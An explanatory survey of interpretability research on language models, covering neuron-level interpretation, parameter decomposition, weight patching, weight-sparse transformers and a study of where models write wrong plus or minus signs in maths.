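Adjusting a single neuron in layer 23, which responds to "is" in phrases about state capitals, made Llama name the state instead of the capital for most of the 50 questions the team wrote. So Llama, like Haiku, seems to have the state available as an intermediate result, and this evidence comes from the model's own neurons, without a second network.

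The agreement between two models and two kinds of part is good evidence for the two-step account, but not as strong as it seems. The researchers were looking for Anthropic's six groups when they chose 23 neurons out of 257. The labels are also loose, since one of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". Like the feature-based method, this one holds the attention patterns fixed when it estimates effects, so using neurons instead of features doesn't recover the missing steps in attention.

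Ameisen and colleagues had compared their transcoders with neurons, and the transcoders did better on every measure, but they had first set every neuron below a chosen threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues argue that a fairer comparison would keep the whole tracing procedure and only replace the transcoder features with neurons. Neurons also need no extra training, and no error nodes, since together they make up the MLP output exactly. But Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably full circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Other researchers use neither neurons nor transcoder features, and split up the weights instead of the activations, an approach called parameter decomposition.

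### How many neurons have one job

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped make the original case against neurons, published a much broader defence of them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons in current models can be understood directly.

Cammarata's main estimate is for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in this model can take positive or negative values, and he treats these two sides, which he calls poles, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He calls the audit preliminary. The figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job. For example, a "Titanic"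 neuron activates most strongly for the ship, but also weakly for other voyages and steam engines.

Cammarata's argument against superposition rests largely on the old image network. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to pointed, V-shaped outlines, including those of foxes and flames. Another standard example was a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and a colleague had thought this stored the car for later neurons to read back, but he now says that no later neuron reads that combination. When he trained similar networks with more modern designs, at the same size and on the same data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, whereas almost none had been before.

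He proposes that the remaining polysemanticity has a different cause, which he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it starts responding to patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find an arbitrary mixture of patterns, but its development shows why they belong together.

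Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, and said that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. The "iy" neuron has a single meaning if "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job because of their shared history. But a researcher who ablates it to find out whether the model uses the concept of doing things oneself will still disturb some words that merely contain those letters. Cammarata thinks that little depends on where one draws the line between one meaning and several, and that the reason two things share a neuron matters more. That seems right for a theory of how networks learn, but the line matters for a causal claim about one answer, which has to specify which of the neuron's jobs produced the effect.

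The reported improvement is also smaller than it first appears. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and many readers compared this with the new 90%. The blogger thezvi notes that the two figures aren't comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with current tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Since the model is the same, the gain must come from better tools, a more generous standard, or both.

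Nanda also worries that even if each neuron is partly understandable, it is hard to guarantee that nothing is missing. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something dangerous in combination with an unrelated neuron. Even an accurate label for a single neuron can't rule this out, because the effect would depend on the combination. Researchers can look for such combinations by tracing circuits, but only on the prompts they think to trace.

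### Sparse shares and large numbers

Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues of Cammarata followed the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many MLP blocks and a router sends each token to a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's loss, the measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers concede that some are genuinely polysemantic.

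They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, although it covered only strong activations. A description that can substitute for a neuron is better evidence than a plausible label, because it can be used to predict what the network will do.

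A separate group, posting on the forum LessWrong as inneratom-ai, tested whether the sparsity holds in 23 open models. For *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the group kept only the strongest neurons on each token and measured how many each model needed for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

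| Model family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

Goodfire's 7.8% figure also leaves out one MLP block that the Qwen model uses for every token. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule.

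These numbers are consistent with the finding that 200 neurons sufficed for subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues measured one choice between two verbs and set the other neurons to their averages, while this test covers all the model's predictions on ordinary text and sets the other neurons to zero. A small set of neurons can therefore be enough for one narrow behaviour even if the model's general behaviour requires many more. The table is evidence against Cammarata's hope that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding the parts of interest, at least if one has to follow hundreds of thousands of neurons for every word.

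### Anthropic's return to neurons

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's research blog in November 2026 as part of its fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron contributes to the output as well as which inputs activate it. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so its output can have a stable meaning even if its inputs vary. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 helps the model produce "John" on two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its output has one function, which the automatic description of its inputs doesn't mention.

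In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and in most of those layers the outputs kept roughly the same meaning. This suggests that a neuron's layer matters less to its meaning than one might expect, which may partly explain why editing a fact works at so many depths.

Making a model get a fact wrong still usually meant changing many neurons, although most of them represented something related to the fact. Someone explaining an answer can interpret such a group of neurons, but can't point to a single one where the answer is stored.

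In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their inputs and outputs and compared them with methods that need training. For steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change a model's behaviour, the neurons worked about as well as the trained methods. For detecting harmful text, they usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The researchers also used neurons to examine models that other teams had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods used to remove this knowledge appeared only to hide it.

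## Locating a capability in the weights

Neurons and transcoder features are activations, so they exist only while a network processes an input. Only the weights remain after training, so a claim that training put a capability in a particular place is a claim about weights. Activation patching can be misleading as evidence for such a claim. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Weight Patching* that a component may look critical because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier components, even if the capability lies mostly in the weights of those earlier components.

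### Source and route

In a made-up example, an engineer trains a copy of a base model to write in capital letters on request. This tuning changes a single neuron, N, in an early layer, so that N responds when the prompt includes a request for capitals. An attention head, H, in a middle layer has the same weights in both models and copies N's signal to the position where the model starts its answer. An experimenter gives both models the same prompt and copies something from the tuned model into the base model.

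| Component | Copying its activation | Copying its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron N | The signal reaches the answer | The signal reaches the answer |
| Head H | The signal reaches the answer | Nothing changes |

Copying H's activation works because the tuned model computed it after N had responded. The capability comes from N, and H only passes on its effect. Activation patching identifies both but does not distinguish their roles, while copying weights identifies only N.

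### Patching weights between two models

Sun and colleagues applied this test to instruction following. They used three pairs of Meta's Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model and a version tuned to follow instructions. The six tasks came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas, using only capital letters or adding a title.

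A model has to keep following such an instruction throughout a long answer, so a single logit difference is a poor measure of success. The team measured an internal signal instead.

1. Run the tuned model on prompts with the instruction and on the same prompts without it. Average the difference between the residual streams at one token position. This gives a direction for the instruction at each layer.
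2. Steer the base model with each layer's direction in turn, and keep the layer where this best makes the model follow the instruction. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the default was layer 17 of 28.
3. Give the base model and the tuned model the same prompt, with the instruction, and measure how closely the residual stream at the chosen layer matches the direction.
4. Copy one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model, run the base model on the same prompt again, and measure the match again.

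The effect is the share of the gap between the two models that the copied weights close, normalised as in activation patching. For a neuron, the patch replaces the weights that determine when it responds and the weights that write its output. For a head, it replaces only the query and output weights, because several heads share key and value weights in newer Llama models. This may understate the importance of heads, since tuning could also have changed their key and value weights.

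The researchers also copied activations from the tuned model to the base model, using the same prompts and the same score. On the capital-letters task, activation patching mainly picked out attention heads in the middle layers and the neurons near them, while weight patching mainly picked out neurons in early layers. The two sets of components overlapped little.

Activation patching identified a set of heads. Disabling a few of them badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring those few in the base model recovered little of it. Disabling the early neurons identified by weight patching did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. We would expect this if the behaviour originated in the neurons and the heads transmitted it.

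To test whether the neurons feed the heads, the team took the top 20 heads from activation patching and traced which neurons' weight changes would best supply each one. In the smallest model, these neurons overlapped with those found by weight patching by 54% on average for the best-matching head, and by 35% on average across all 20 heads. The larger models gave similar figures. However, both methods use the same weight changes, so their results would probably overlap somewhat even if the neurons did not feed the heads.

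The neuron rankings are also based mostly on estimates. Patching every neuron separately took about 25 hours in the smallest model and 20 days in the largest, so the team used gradients to estimate the effects in seconds. For the top 1,000 neurons, the estimates matched exact patching on 80% of neurons in the smallest model but only 49% in the largest.

A behavioural test gives some support to the rankings. Copying the weights of only the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base models recovered a substantial part of the instruction following, and the weight-patching rankings did better than the activation-patching ones. But the six tasks were those whose steering directions worked well, and the directions for the benchmark's other tasks were too weak to use.

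Weight patching can only find differences between two models, much as activation patching can only find differences between two prompts. Suppose the base model could already detect a request for capitals, and tuning only connected the detector to the answer. Weight patching would find the new connection but miss the detector. The method is therefore more useful for finding what tuning changed than for explaining how a model does something it could already do.

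### Splitting one network's weights

Parameter decomposition needs only one model. It splits the weights into parts that add up to the original weights, with each part as simple as possible and as few parts as possible needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on any given input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) set out these conditions in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* and credit the approach to Braun and colleagues, who introduced an attribution-based version in early 2025.

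A layer with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two outputs is enough to show how this works. Its four weights give the outputs (2*a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*). Here are three ways to split the weights into two parts, each written as the pair of outputs it produces.

| Split | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| By input | (2*a*, *a*) | (*b*, 2*b*) |
| By output | (2*a* + *b*, 0) | (0, *a* + 2*b*) |
| By sum and difference | (1.5(*a* + *b*), 1.5(*a* + *b*)) | (0.5(*a* − *b*), 0.5(*b* − *a*)) |

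In every row, the two parts add up to the original layer. Every part is also rank-one, like the matrix ROME adds to edit a fact, so the three splits are equally simple as measured by rank.

Suppose the network receives only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). For (1, 0), the correct output is (2, 1). With the split by input, part 1 gives (2, 1) and part 2 gives (0, 0), so part 2 is unnecessary. For (0, 1), part 1 is unnecessary. With either of the other splits, both parts contribute to every output. Parameter decomposition would therefore yield the split by input.

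Now suppose the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1). The difference part gives (0, 0) for the first, and the sum part gives (0, 0) for the second, so the best split is by sum and difference. The weights have not changed, so on this definition, which parts they contain depends on the inputs the network receives.

### Checking that unused parts are unused

The three conditions can still admit parts that have nothing to do with how the network works. For example, we could add a third part, (5*a*, 0), and a fourth, (−5*a*, 0), which cancel each other. For the input (1, 0), removing both leaves the answer at (2, 1), so a test that removes all the supposedly unused parts together does not reveal the problem. Removing only the third part changes the answer to (−3, 1).

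Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Someone could invent a separate part for every training input that gives the right output for that input by itself, plus one more part that makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition would reproduce each training output using a single part, but it would only be a lookup table.

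To exclude such cases, an experimenter must be able to remove the unused parts, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. A second neural network estimates each part's importance for each token as a number *g* between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each part by some strength between *g* and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A part with *g* = 1 always keeps its full strength, while a part with *g* = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1.

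There are too many combinations of strengths to try them all, so the stochastic method, from mid-2025, draws the strengths at random. Its 2026 successor, adversarial parameter decomposition, also uses gradients to search for the strengths that change the output most. An extra penalty on how often a part matters makes a part less likely to combine several unrelated jobs.

### A whole language model in parts

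The attribution-based method worked on toy models, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* extended the approach to slightly larger ones. Later work applied the stochastic method to a single layer of GPT-2 Small. Bushnaq and colleagues used the adversarial version to decompose a complete language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They split every weight matrix except those that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores.

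The result had about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of only 205 mattered for any one token. The number in use seems to depend on the model rather than the method. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many parts, the method still used between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently). Transcoders trained on the same model, by contrast, used more features when more were available.

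The parts often spanned several attention heads. In one layer, a query part and a key part together made the model attend to recent tokens. Removing the interaction between them eliminated this attention in every head of the layer that had shown it. An experimenter who patched heads one at a time would have found several "previous token heads", each doing a share of the same operation.

The most instructive example is the prompt "The princess lost", which the model continues with "her" with a probability of 0.586. The researchers first searched for the fewest parts that could produce "her" with everything else switched off. They found six, in two pathways:

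- Two parts in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess", and two in the last layer's attention carry the information that she is female to the position of "lost".
- Two parts in the third layer's MLP respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

These six parts gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did, and they also worked when "lady" replaced "princess". They would be an excellent explanation by the standards of most circuit research, but the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 when the adversarial search chose the strengths of the remaining parts.

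The researchers then searched for a set that could withstand such interference and found one with 150 parts. Under the same test, this larger set gave "her" a probability of 0.443. Many of the extra parts presumably matter because they suppress other answers, an effect that doesn't show when everything else is off. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much of the research on circuits has this flaw. The three-connection circuit that scored 86.7% on the name task in GPT-2 may well be an example.

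For "The prince lost", the six-part circuit had a similar structure, but the parts that carried gender responded to both male and female contexts. When the team ran the princess prompt with only these six parts, the model output "his". This suggests that "his" is the default and that the model needs a "female" signal to override it.

The decomposition is not yet as faithful as the method requires. After 20 steps of adversarial search, its outputs had a moderate divergence of 0.83 from the original model's, where 0 means identical predictions. After 160 steps the divergence was 25, so some combinations of the parts marked as unused clearly did matter. Bushnaq and colleagues expect to improve on this, but they don't want perfect robustness. An adversary can combine tiny amounts of interference from thousands of inactive parts into a large effect that would almost never occur in practice, and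 a description that included all those parts would be useless. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

The decomposition also loses some of the model's ability. With the unused parts set to random strengths or turned off, the decomposed model predicted only as well as the original model did after 8% to 27% of its training computation.

### Larger models

In their LessWrong post on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called the approach more or less ready for use at scale. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) are less optimistic in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They ran the adversarial method on one weight matrix in each of three models and tested whether the parts had recognisable meanings. An AI judge sees four passages on which a part is active and one on which a different part is active, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20%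 of the time.

| Model | Adversarial decomposition | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues ran the rival method themselves, and its developers might have tuned it better. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, on their own four-layer model, the method's parts were about as easy to interpret as the features of ordinary transcoders. Still, the method's scores on the two larger models stayed near chance when Cao's team tried settings that should have favoured it.

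Their own method trains each part to help reproduce the output of the matrix it belongs to, so the training signal does not have to pass through all the later layers. It also ties each part to a feature in the activations, so that the part switches on exactly when the feature is active. Deleting selected parts from the weights of Qwen-3-8B changed a target feature 6.7 times as selectively as deleting random parts. Deleting parts selected with the adversarial method was 0.9 times as selective as deleting random parts.

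However, Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that the parts add up to the original weights, because they found that it had mixed or negative effects. How far parameter decomposition has scaled therefore depends on how strictly it is defined. Under the strict definition, the largest model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in full has 67 million parameters. Under the looser one, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, but only one matrix of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

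In GPT-2 Small, the method found the name circuit again, this time in the weights. Parts of a duplicate token head (3.0) and an induction head (5.5) fed into S-inhibition head 8.6, as Wang and colleagues had proposed from patching activations. Deleting one query part and one key part from head 8.6 greatly reduced its attention to the repeated name. The agreement is reassuring because the method had no information about the circuit during training. But some parts were less specific than the steps in the original account. One part in head 5.5 responded to a token that follows any name, whereas the circuit requires one that follows "John".

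### Models with most weights at zero

Another approach is to train a model whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero. A neuron in an ordinary transformer can read from and write to every dimension of the residual stream. A neuron in these sparse models has only a few nonzero weights, so a person can trace each of its inputs and outputs.

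One of their circuits completes strings in Python code, which must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened them. The circuit works in three steps.

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer respond. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer looks for a position where the first neuron is active, and so attends to the opening mark.
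3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. A positive signal raises the score of a double mark, and a negative signal raises the score of a single one.

One of the two neurons determines where the head attends, and the other determines what it copies. Reversing the sign of the second neuron should therefore make the model close the string with the wrong mark.

On average across the team's tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Ablating only the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task. As with the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, this makes a separate backup circuit unlikely.

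Models of a given size predict text less well as more of their weights become zero. Larger models improve this trade-off between sparsity and capability, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than commercial models have.

Even a perfectly readable sparse model would not show how an ordinary one works, because training under a different constraint may produce a different algorithm. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two with bridges, linear maps that translate between the activations of an existing ordinary model and those of a sparse model. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together so that a run could pass through some layers of one model and some of the other and still predict text well. This shows that the two models hold similar information at matching layers. Finding out whether the ordinary model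 also uses the same steps would take interventions on that model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It looked for explanations of single weights in sparse models and in ordinary ones, including the 70-million-parameter Pythia. It found explanations for a substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, but not for a substantial share of those in the ordinary models.

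### Several splits of the same weights

Weights have an advantage over activations for locating a computation because they are the same for every input. A part found on one prompt is still there on the next. A claim about weights can also distinguish the source of information from the route it takes through the network, and an engineer can use the claim to edit the network permanently.

But Cao and colleagues note that a weight matrix generally has many possible decompositions, and they use activations to choose between them. Some such information is necessary because, as the two-input layer showed, the right split can change with the inputs. Parameter decomposition therefore still has the non-uniqueness problem that Méloux and colleagues found in small networks, although its more demanding tests narrow the choice. There may also be no good parts to find. In the comments on *Interpreting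 Language Model Parameters*, one reader doubted that transformers are sparse enough for complete explanations of this kind. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves say that we can call the parts a network's true mechanisms only if we first accept that networks outside toy examples have such mechanisms.

For a single output, the component that carries a signal matters as much as the one that produces it. In the capital-letters example, H is a cause of the tuned model's answer even though tuning didn't change it. An engineer could stop the capitals by disabling either H or N. Disabling H would also interrupt anything else H carries, and it would leave N's signal in the residual stream, where another head could pick it up. Disabling N would remove only the signal, because N has no other job in this example.

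## Sign errors written in known layers that resist change in some models

In the capital-letters example, disabling either N or H stops the capitals because the signal has only one route to the answer. Real networks usually have more routes, so an engineer can identify a part that causes an output and still fail to change the output by editing that part. For example, a layer that contributes 3 logits to an 18-logit lead is a cause of the answer, but removing it leaves a lead of 15 and the same answer. A researcher can establish that a part is a cause by showing that changing it makes a difference, but to establish that changing it is a reliable way to change the output, they must also show that the difference is large enough on most inputs and doesn't ruin other answers.

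In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) tested whether finding the layers that write an error makes it possible to change the error by intervening there. They applied the same localisation procedure and intervention to five models that make the same kind of mistake.

### One wrong sign in a correct calculation

The mistake is a single wrong plus or minus sign. The determinant of a 4×4 matrix is a sum of four terms whose signs alternate, starting with plus. On one problem, Qwen-2.5-72B put a minus before the third term instead of a plus. That term was −4 × 30, so the extra minus turned −120 into +120. The model then added the terms correctly and got 323 instead of 83. The second task was integration by parts, a calculus rule (∫*u* d*v* = *uv* − ∫*v* d*u*) that introduces a new minus sign with each use.

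The five open models were Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Stronger models make fewer of these errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made none on the benchmark that the determinant problems came from. Collecting enough errors took thousands of problems per model. AI judges kept a wrong answer only if the first wrong value was correct except for its sign. The final set had 3,253 cases, of which 1,528 were errors and the rest were correct solutions for comparison.

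The team used 1,000 of these cases to choose which layers to test, set up the intervention and define success. Before scoring the other 2,253, they committed six predictions per model to a public repository, each with a numerical pass mark. They withdrew one pass mark before measuring anything, and 23 of the remaining 29 predictions passed. Four of the other six were near-misses in Gemma, where the layers chosen in advance were not the best ones. The count includes predictions that an intervention would fail in Phi-4. Because the pass marks came from the same models' earlier cases, the score shows that the results repeat on new problems, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could predict them for a new model.

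### When the sign appears and which layers write it

For each case, the researchers gave the model its own written solution up to the token just before the sign and examined the residual stream at that token. They tracked the written sign's lead, which is its logit minus the opposite sign's logit.

One readout was the logit lens, which first appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2020. It converts the residual stream after an early or middle layer into token scores, as if the network ended there. Benz and colleagues used the same method to see when "Germany" emerged as the answer for Elon Musk's birthplace. The other readout was direct logit attribution, which calculates how much each component's own output adds to the lead. Apart from a rescaling step, the logit lens gives the running total of the contributions that direct logit attribution lists separately, as in this made-up network.

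| Stage | Added to the lead of minus (attribution) | Lead so far (logit lens) |
|---|---|---|
| Token vector | +1 | 1 |
| Early layers | −2 | −1 |
| Middle layers | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second-last layer | +4 | 3.5 |
| Last layer | +2 | 5.5 |

In the real models, the lead usually stayed near or below zero through the middle of the network and rose steeply at the end. It peaked in the last quarter of the layers for 72% to 97% of determinant errors and 70% to 100% of integration-by-parts errors, depending on the model. Correct signs appeared just as late, except in Gemma's determinants. In four of the five models, the sign also appeared late on plain subtractions such as 476 − 675, which those models got right every time.

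These shares leave out cases where the written sign finished with a lead of less than 2 logits. The cut-off matters most for Mistral-Small, where late peaks made up 95% of the determinant errors that passed it but only 52% of all held-out determinant errors. An early peak also does not always mean that the model settled on the sign early. In Qwen, the closing brackets that often come just before a sign favour a minus by almost 5 logits before any layer has run, probably because a minus often followed them in the training text. In all 28 determinant errors where Qwen's lead peaked early, this preference disappeared in the middle layers, and the model settled on the sign near the end.

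Agarwal and colleagues take the flat middle as evidence that no earlier layer computed the error and passed it on. The logit lens can't show this, because it detects only information already in the form of a score for a token. Alpaca, for example, seems to compare a price with its bounds around layer 10 of 32, well before it outputs yes or no. A model could likewise miscount the alternating signs in an early layer and turn the mistake into a minus only at the end. The readouts locate where the model writes the sign, which is not necessarily where it miscounts.

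Attribution does not always predict the effect of removing a head. The largest contribution from any attention head was 2.89 logits, from a head in Phi-4's layer 36 on determinants, but removing that head had almost no effect. In Gemma, removing some heads that contributed nothing directly changed the lead, because those heads act through later MLP blocks.

### Layers that push minus and layers that amplify

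In each model, a few late MLP blocks contributed most to the lead. To find out what these blocks do, the team compared cases where the model wrote a minus with cases where it wrote a plus. The table shows one of these blocks for each model, on determinant errors.

| Layer | When the model wrote minus | When the model wrote plus | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 75 | 1.74 towards minus | 0.72 towards minus | Always pushes minus |
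| Gemma, 58 | 2.18 towards minus | 0.98 towards minus | Always pushes minus |
| Llama, 79 | 1.13 towards minus | 2.99 towards plus | Amplifies |
| Phi-4, 39 | 0.97 towards minus | 1.56 towards plus | Amplifies |
| Mistral-Small, 39 | 0.18 towards minus | 0.14 towards minus | Unclear |

Agarwal and colleagues call the first kind stamps and the second amplifiers. Qwen also has a rescue layer, layer 77, which opposes the push toward minus, most strongly when the model ends up writing a plus. On their account, Qwen writes a wrong minus when its default push toward minus goes unopposed. The roles are not entirely fixed, since Gemma's layer 58 amplifies on integration by parts and on determinants that the model gets right.

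None of the main layers always pushes toward plus. Wrong minuses also outnumbered wrong pluses by about two to one, though Gemma made more of the plus errors. This may be because written mathematics marks negative results ("−67") but usually leaves positive ones unmarked, so a model sees far more minuses than pluses where a sign could go. Nobody has yet counted the signs in training text to check. In Qwen, layer 78 already pushed toward minus before the model was trained to follow instructions, and that training strengthened the push.

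### Subtracting the sign direction

The team first tested whether these layers cause the sign. Removing one layer's push usually had little effect, except in Llama. Removing the push from five late layers at once had a much larger effect in some models. On Llama's integration by parts errors, this cut the wrong sign's average lead from 14.61 to 7.52. Removing the push from random sets of five layers cut the lead by only 0.29 on average.

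To change the sign, they used a single direction *d*, the vector that raises the score of a minus and lowers that of a plus by the same amount. They calculated it from the weights that convert the residual stream into token scores. At two of the late layers, they replaced the MLP block's output *h* with

new output = *h* − α (*h*·*d*) *d*

Here *h*·*d* is the size of the layer's push along *d*, and α is the strength. With α = 1, the push disappears. The main results use α = 3, which reverses and doubles the push, so a layer that pushed toward minus by 2 now pushes toward plus by 4. This tests whether the layers can be used to control the sign, but it is weaker evidence of how much they normally contribute to it.

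The table compares how late each model settles on its sign with how many held-out wrong minuses the subtraction flipped to plus.

| Model | Errors peaking late (determinants, integrals) | Flipped, determinants | Flipped, integrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72%, 70% | 17 of 41 (41%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80%, 100% | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94%, 97% | 42 of 121 (35%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
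| Mistral-Small-24B | 95%, 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Phi-4 | 97%, 100% | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |

A random direction of the same size, applied as a control, flipped 1 of 923 cases across both batches, so the effect depends on the direction and not on disturbing the network in general. The highest figure, 93%, comes from only 14 cases. Llama flipped 8 of 12 in the earlier batch.

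A flip means only that the other sign became more likely as the next token. In 9 of Llama's 42 flips on determinants, the replayed model already favoured the right sign and the subtraction reversed it. The team could not check at scale whether the models went on to reach the right answer, because at high strengths the models often produced no readable final answer.

### Removing minuses without removing mistakes

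The same subtraction also breaks correct signs. On determinants that Llama had solved correctly, it broke 131 of 138 minus signs and none of the 72 plus signs. In Qwen it broke 66 of 159 correct minus signs and no correct plus signs, and in Mistral-Small it broke most correct signs of both kinds. The direction represents "minus" whether the minus is right or wrong. Applying the subtraction to every solution would therefore break more answers than it fixed, and applying it only to wrong signs would require already knowing which signs are wrong.

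Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The team replaced a late layer's activation in an error run with its average from correct runs, and this repaired almost no errors. The late layers behave in much the same way whether the sign is right or wrong. They cause the model to write a minus rather than a plus, but they don't explain why it wrote the wrong one. An explanation would require finding how the late layers receive information about which sign the calculation needs, which the team did not investigate.

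### Why Phi-4 resists

Phi-4 had the latest peaks of all five models and was the hardest to change. The subtraction lowered the wrong sign's lead by an average of 8.8 logits on determinants, almost twice as much as in Llama, but Phi-4's leads were much larger to begin with. In the first batch of determinant errors, its median lead was 17.8 logits, or odds of about 50 million to 1. The median was roughly 5.5 to 7.5 in most batches from Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and between 0.5 and 3 in Mistral-Small. The subtraction cut Phi-4's lead roughly in half, so only the cases with the smallest leads flipped. In the first batch, only two cases flipped across both tasks, with starting leads of 3.5 and 3.75 logits.

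The other reason is redundancy, since about 15 of Phi-4's MLP layers add to the wrong sign's lead. The two layers under test account for only 19% of the MLP layers' contribution to that lead on determinants and 26% on integration by parts. Replacing the outputs of all 15 layers with their averages lowered the lead on determinants by just 1.34. Other components probably compensate, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 Small, though attribution may also have overestimated the effect of these 15 layers.

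Much stronger interventions can overcome this resistance. At α = 12, subtraction at one layer flipped 29 of 40 integration by parts errors, but the average push was larger than the lead in any case, so it would have overridden whatever the model had computed. Setting the strength for each case from its measured response still flipped only 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration by parts errors.

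Whether Phi-4 shows that localisation fails to give control depends on what counts as localisation. The study measures it by the share of errors that peak in the last quarter of the network, which is ten layers in Phi-4. In a stricter test, removing the five chosen layers together lowered Phi-4's lead on held-out determinants by only 0.19, while removing random sets of five layers lowered it by 2.70 on average. By that standard, the study had not located the sign in those layers. Phi-4 therefore gives more reason to doubt readouts than to doubt causal tests.

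Causal tests don't always predict how easily a model can be steered either. Removing the chosen layers barely changed the average lead in Mistral-Small, yet it was among the easiest models to steer, probably because its leads were so small. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that subtraction works better on stamps than on amplifiers, but Llama had the highest flip rate even though its layers are the clearest amplifiers. The size of the lead seems more useful to measure first.

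### Control at a layer the model can do without

Some directions do give reliable control. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found a direction in each layer of two small models that separates English from another language. Adding it in layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B while the model answered English prompts made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same size. The best settings gave fluent text.

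Switching from English to Chinese worked well at layers 17 to 23. Early layers resisted the change, and the last layer switched the language but tended to produce repetitive text. Layers 5 to 7 also worked for switching from English to Spanish.

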